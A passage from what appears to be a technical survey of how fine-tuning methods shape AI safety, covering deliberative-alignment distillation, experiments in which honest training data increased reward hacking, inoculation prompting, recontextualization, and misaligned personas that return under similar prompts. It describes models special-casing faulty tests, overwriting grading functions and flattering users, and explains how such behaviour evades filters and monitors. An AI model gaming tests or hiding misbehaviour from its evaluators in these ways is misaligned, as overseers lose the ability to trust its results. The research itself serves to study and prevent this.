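*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides some evidence of how much supervised fine-tuning contributes to safety in Google's models. Researchers applied only this stage to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. The resulting models scored much like the production versions on a range of safety benchmarks. Imitation can therefore account for most of a model's measured safety behaviour. The result doesn't show that rules removed from the prompt made the imitated text safe, since Gemini's training data may come from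 a different process.

### What the student keeps from its base model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied the method to open models. Their teachers were reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the six students had between 0.5 and 14 billion. For each harmful request, the teacher saw the policy for that kind of harm. They then removed the policy from the prompt, filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and trained an adapter for each student on the remaining answers.

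Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Very small teachers harmed general performance. The largest student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students' safety was also unreliable. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that a student had answered unsafely in a single attempt received safe answers in more than half of the eight samples. The students could already apply the rules but didn't always do so, much as models in earlier sections solved some problems only in some attempts.

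To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang measured the KL divergence between the trained student and its base model over the tokens of each answer. The divergence was lower for unsafe answers, which means the student gave their tokens nearly the same probabilities as the base model did. The two models' internal representations at the end of the answer separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly than the divergence did. Choosing whichever of eight answers was least similar to the base model cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The selection still helped after a further stage of GRPO, with reductions of 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. However, it lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

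Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the base model. A simpler reading is that the training data have a distinctive style, with reasoning about policies before the answer, and that the measure picks out answers that lack it. Either way, the model could still produce the old behaviour. Rejection fine-tuning never trains on unsafe answers, so it makes them less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of safe ones on the requests in its training set. An attack worded differently may still get the original response. GRPO does penalise unsafe answers, but it didn't remove the problem either. Llama Guard was the filter, the GRPO reward and the judge in the tests, so any answer that fooled it would have counted as safe at every stage.

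### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, used nearly the same steps with a bad instruction in place of the rules. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. They gave GPT-4o-mini a programming problem and its tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for its input, which counted as a hack.

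The researchers used a system prompt to tell the model that it had to pass the tests, even if this required special cases, and would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones and used a language model as a judge to discard any remaining hacks. They then read many of the solutions and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final training set had 146 examples.

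They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the encouraging prompt still in place and another with it removed, then tested both on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the prompt hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest solutions, but the copy trained without it hacked significantly more.

Missed hacks are unlikely to explain the effect, because the researchers had first seen it in a multiple-choice version, in which the model picked one of two programs and no judge had to decide which was the hack.

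Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest examples with the prompt removed led to nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt kept. This is less alarming than it sounds because, as a reader of their post pointed out, a model trained on hacks with the prompt in view can learn to hack when told to, so such training is a weak way to produce hacking in general. Training on hacks with the prompt removed had the strongest effect, as expected.

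### How the reasoning carries the tendency

The filter checked the program, but the model also trained on the reasoning before it. That reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the accepted examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one of them as wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, but a test expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model's reasoning identified this error and included a plan to return the first number "in specific cases to comply with the provided assertions". The model then wrote a correct program, so the filter accepted the example.

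In school mathematics, a filter on final answers let through faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right number. Here the answers were right and the reasoning often contained no error, but it still showed that the prompt, since removed, had made the model concerned with passing the tests.

Write z for the reasoning, a for the program and c for the encouraging prompt. The accepted examples follow

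q(z,a|x) = π(z|x,c) π(a|x,z,c) r(x,a) / p(x,c).

The check r depends only on the program, so the filter changes how common a kind of reasoning is only as far as that reasoning affects the outcome. Suppose 60% of the attempts under the encouraging prompt dwell on the tests, and 60% of those end honestly, compared with 72% of all attempts. Keeping every honest attempt would then reduce the share that dwell on the tests from 60% to 60 × 0.60 / 0.72 = 50%. Most of the prompt's influence on the reasoning would remain after filtering.

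A model that reproduced q perfectly would still never hack, because all the reasoning in the training set leads to honest programs. But 146 examples are too few to teach the model to match q, and training changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens the most (in proportion to 1 − p, as before). The model already writes honest programs most of the time, so training on those tokens changes it little. It changes more from training on the reasoning about how to pass the tests, which is less likely without the prompt.

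The following figures are invented, but they show how honest examples could increase hacking.

| Without the encouraging prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that dwell on the tests | 10% | 40% |
| Hacks among those attempts | 40% | 30% |
| Hacks among other attempts | 5% | 5% |
| Hacks overall | 8.5% | 15% |

The model is more honest when it thinks about the tests, but it thinks about them four times as often, so it hacks more overall. A model that already thinks about the tests most of the time would have less to learn from the reasoning, so the honest endings should matter more. The results from other OpenAI models fit this explanation. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the prompt increased hacking by GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start. In every model, removing the prompt still led to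 more hacking than keeping it.

Subliminal learning is a rival explanation, but it can't easily account for the transfer to other models. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the text has no visible connection to that trait, and the effect usually depends on both models having the same base. It could have contributed to the result in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. Training on the programs without the reasoning would separate the two explanations, and the researchers agree that this test would be valuable. The experiment is small and covers a single coding task.

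### What a filter can and can't select

When a reader suggested filtering the reasoning too, the researchers guessed that halving the share of examples that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Selecting for innocent-looking reasoning is risky, because it favours attempts in which the model considered a hack without writing that down.

Developers who want honest solutions can avoid this problem by sampling under a prompt that is neutral about dishonesty or discourages it. Successes sampled this way are safer than equally honest ones sampled under a prompt that encourages dishonesty, because a filter for correct answers selects only outputs, and an acceptable output can have an unacceptable cause. The same caution applies to any help that raises the success rate by putting pressure on the model.

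Most developers have a worse filter than this experiment did. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines whether the record of a reinforcement learning run can reveal which accepted answers are hacks. The record gives a monitor no advantage in detecting them, even though it includes every prompt, response, label, probability and gradient. The updates depend on the verifier's labels and not on whether an answer is correct, so the record would be the same whether 300 of 1,000 accepted answers were hacks or only ten. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as new tests or human checks. The same argument applies to rejection fine-tuning.

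### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

If removing a bad prompt from the training data makes a model show the resulting behaviour more widely, adding one might limit that behaviour. Two groups proposed this method, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. A developer who has to train on data with an unwanted trait adds an instruction that asks for that trait, then leaves the instruction out when using the model.

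In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on harmless traits. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals.

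They then tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated this wider effect in three data sets, but the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. An instruction about code that didn't mention errors had no such benefit, so the content of the instruction matters.

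Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on hacking. They trained Qwen2-7B on programs that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test, the model hacked less and wrote more correct programs than it did after ordinary training. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was a hack. This is probably because it learned to write valid code in the required format. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

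Tan and colleagues explain the effect by surprise. If the instruction already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, examples of it are less surprising and training changes the model less. Suppose a model would hack 5% of the time under a plain prompt and 90% of the time under the instruction. The push towards hacking is proportional to the factor 1 − p, which is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it.

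If this explanation is right, instructions that elicit the behaviour strongly before training should work best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it worked in four cases. In the fifth case, which used Qwen2-7B, no instruction elicited any hacking before training, yet inoculation still worked, so low surprise can't be the whole explanation. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a mathematics task, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well to reduce flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

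Inoculation works partly by tying what the model learns to the training prompt. Earlier sections treated this as a drawback, because a model trained with advice in its prompt can lose much of its gain when the advice is removed. Inoculation uses the same failure to transfer to suppress unwanted traits. However, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven set-ups and finds that a fixed instruction can also suppress traits the developer wants. Varying the wording of the instruction brought the wanted traits back at test time, but it also brought back more of the unwanted ones.

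### Recontextualization

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, by Azarbal, Gillioz and others, extends the idea to data that the model generates during training. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on them as if they were answers to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. This reverses the prompt change in the experiment with perfect labels. The table compares the methods.

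| Method | Source of the training text | Prompt in the training examples | Result without special instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | Model with safety rules | Rules removed | Model applies the rules |
| Perfect-labels experiment | Model encouraged to hack | Encouragement removed | More hacking |
| Inoculation prompting | Data with an unwanted trait | Request for the trait added | Less of the trait |
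| Recontextualization | Model discouraged from misbehaving | Permission to misbehave | Less misbehaviour |

In each case, training moves the model's behaviour under the second prompt towards the text produced under the first, so the effect depends on how the two prompts differ. Ordinary context distillation only removes text from the prompt, while recontextualization can also add or replace text.

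Recontextualization reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: tailoring answers to the grading criteria in ways that lowered quality, writing special cases for faulty tests, overwriting the grading function, and flattering the user. A developer can use it without correcting the faulty reward. However, the researchers report that in one experiment, which combined GRPO with a strong monitor, it lowered both the training reward and the true reward compared with ordinary training.

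Azarbal reports that the method reduced misbehaviour even when the test prompt encouraged it, and that the relative reduction was largest with those prompts. This is a reply to the worry that training under permissive prompts teaches a model that misbehaviour is acceptable whenever a prompt permits it. The result makes sense because the training text was written under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, whereas in inoculation prompting the training text contains the behaviour that the instruction requests.

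### Behaviour that returns under similar prompts

A model that has learned a trait under one instruction may also show it under others. Tan and colleagues noticed that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of training on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in detail in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

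In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers. When the training examples included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten trained models gave that name in at most 1% of answers when tested without the instruction. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the 31% without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90% in some models and left it at zero in others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at a substantial rate. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought the persona back, so the wording matters here too.

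These models would have passed a test with the instruction removed. A good score on such a test is reassuring when the aim is to keep the benefit of a helpful prompt or memory, because working without that help is the harder condition. When the aim is to keep an unwanted behaviour out, the tests also need to include the original instruction, paraphrases of it and its opposite.

The problem also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, which is what a developer gets when a filter misses some bad examples. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code examples.

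Later work has not removed the weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training and uses an invented token to mark the context in which unsafe behaviour belongs. The behaviour still appeared under prompts without the token, such as one that described the model as "in quarantine mode". Negating the training prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often triggered it too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

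*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to repair an inoculated model with a further round of training. The model answers without the inoculation prompt, then is trained to give the same answers with the prompt restored. This is another form of context distillation, but here the teacher is the model without the context. Paraphrases of the prompt can also trigger the unwanted behaviour, so the evaluation includes them and other indirect cues.

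Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is close to rejection fine-tuning with the instruction kept in the training examples. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. They then trained the model on only the confident wrong answers that contained no word beginning with "a". They added the rule about "a" because a model learns almost nothing from unfiltered samples of its own output under the same prompt.

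With the instruction restored, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to questions on unrelated subjects 11.6% of the time, even though the instruction told it to be truthful and helpful outside trivia. The rate was 21.6% when the model was trained on another model's false answers. Instructions similar or opposite to the original had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. On-policy data thus helped GPT-4.1 and, in a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1, but didn't help Qwen3-32B.

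Including the reasoning behind the false answers also reduced misalignment, whereas reasoning probably spread the hacking in the perfect-labels experiment. The results may differ because the instruction stayed in the prompt when the model was trained on false answers, so the model could attribute those answers to it in its reasoning. In the perfect-labels experiment, the instruction had been removed, and the reasoning trained the model to think about passing the tests without being asked.
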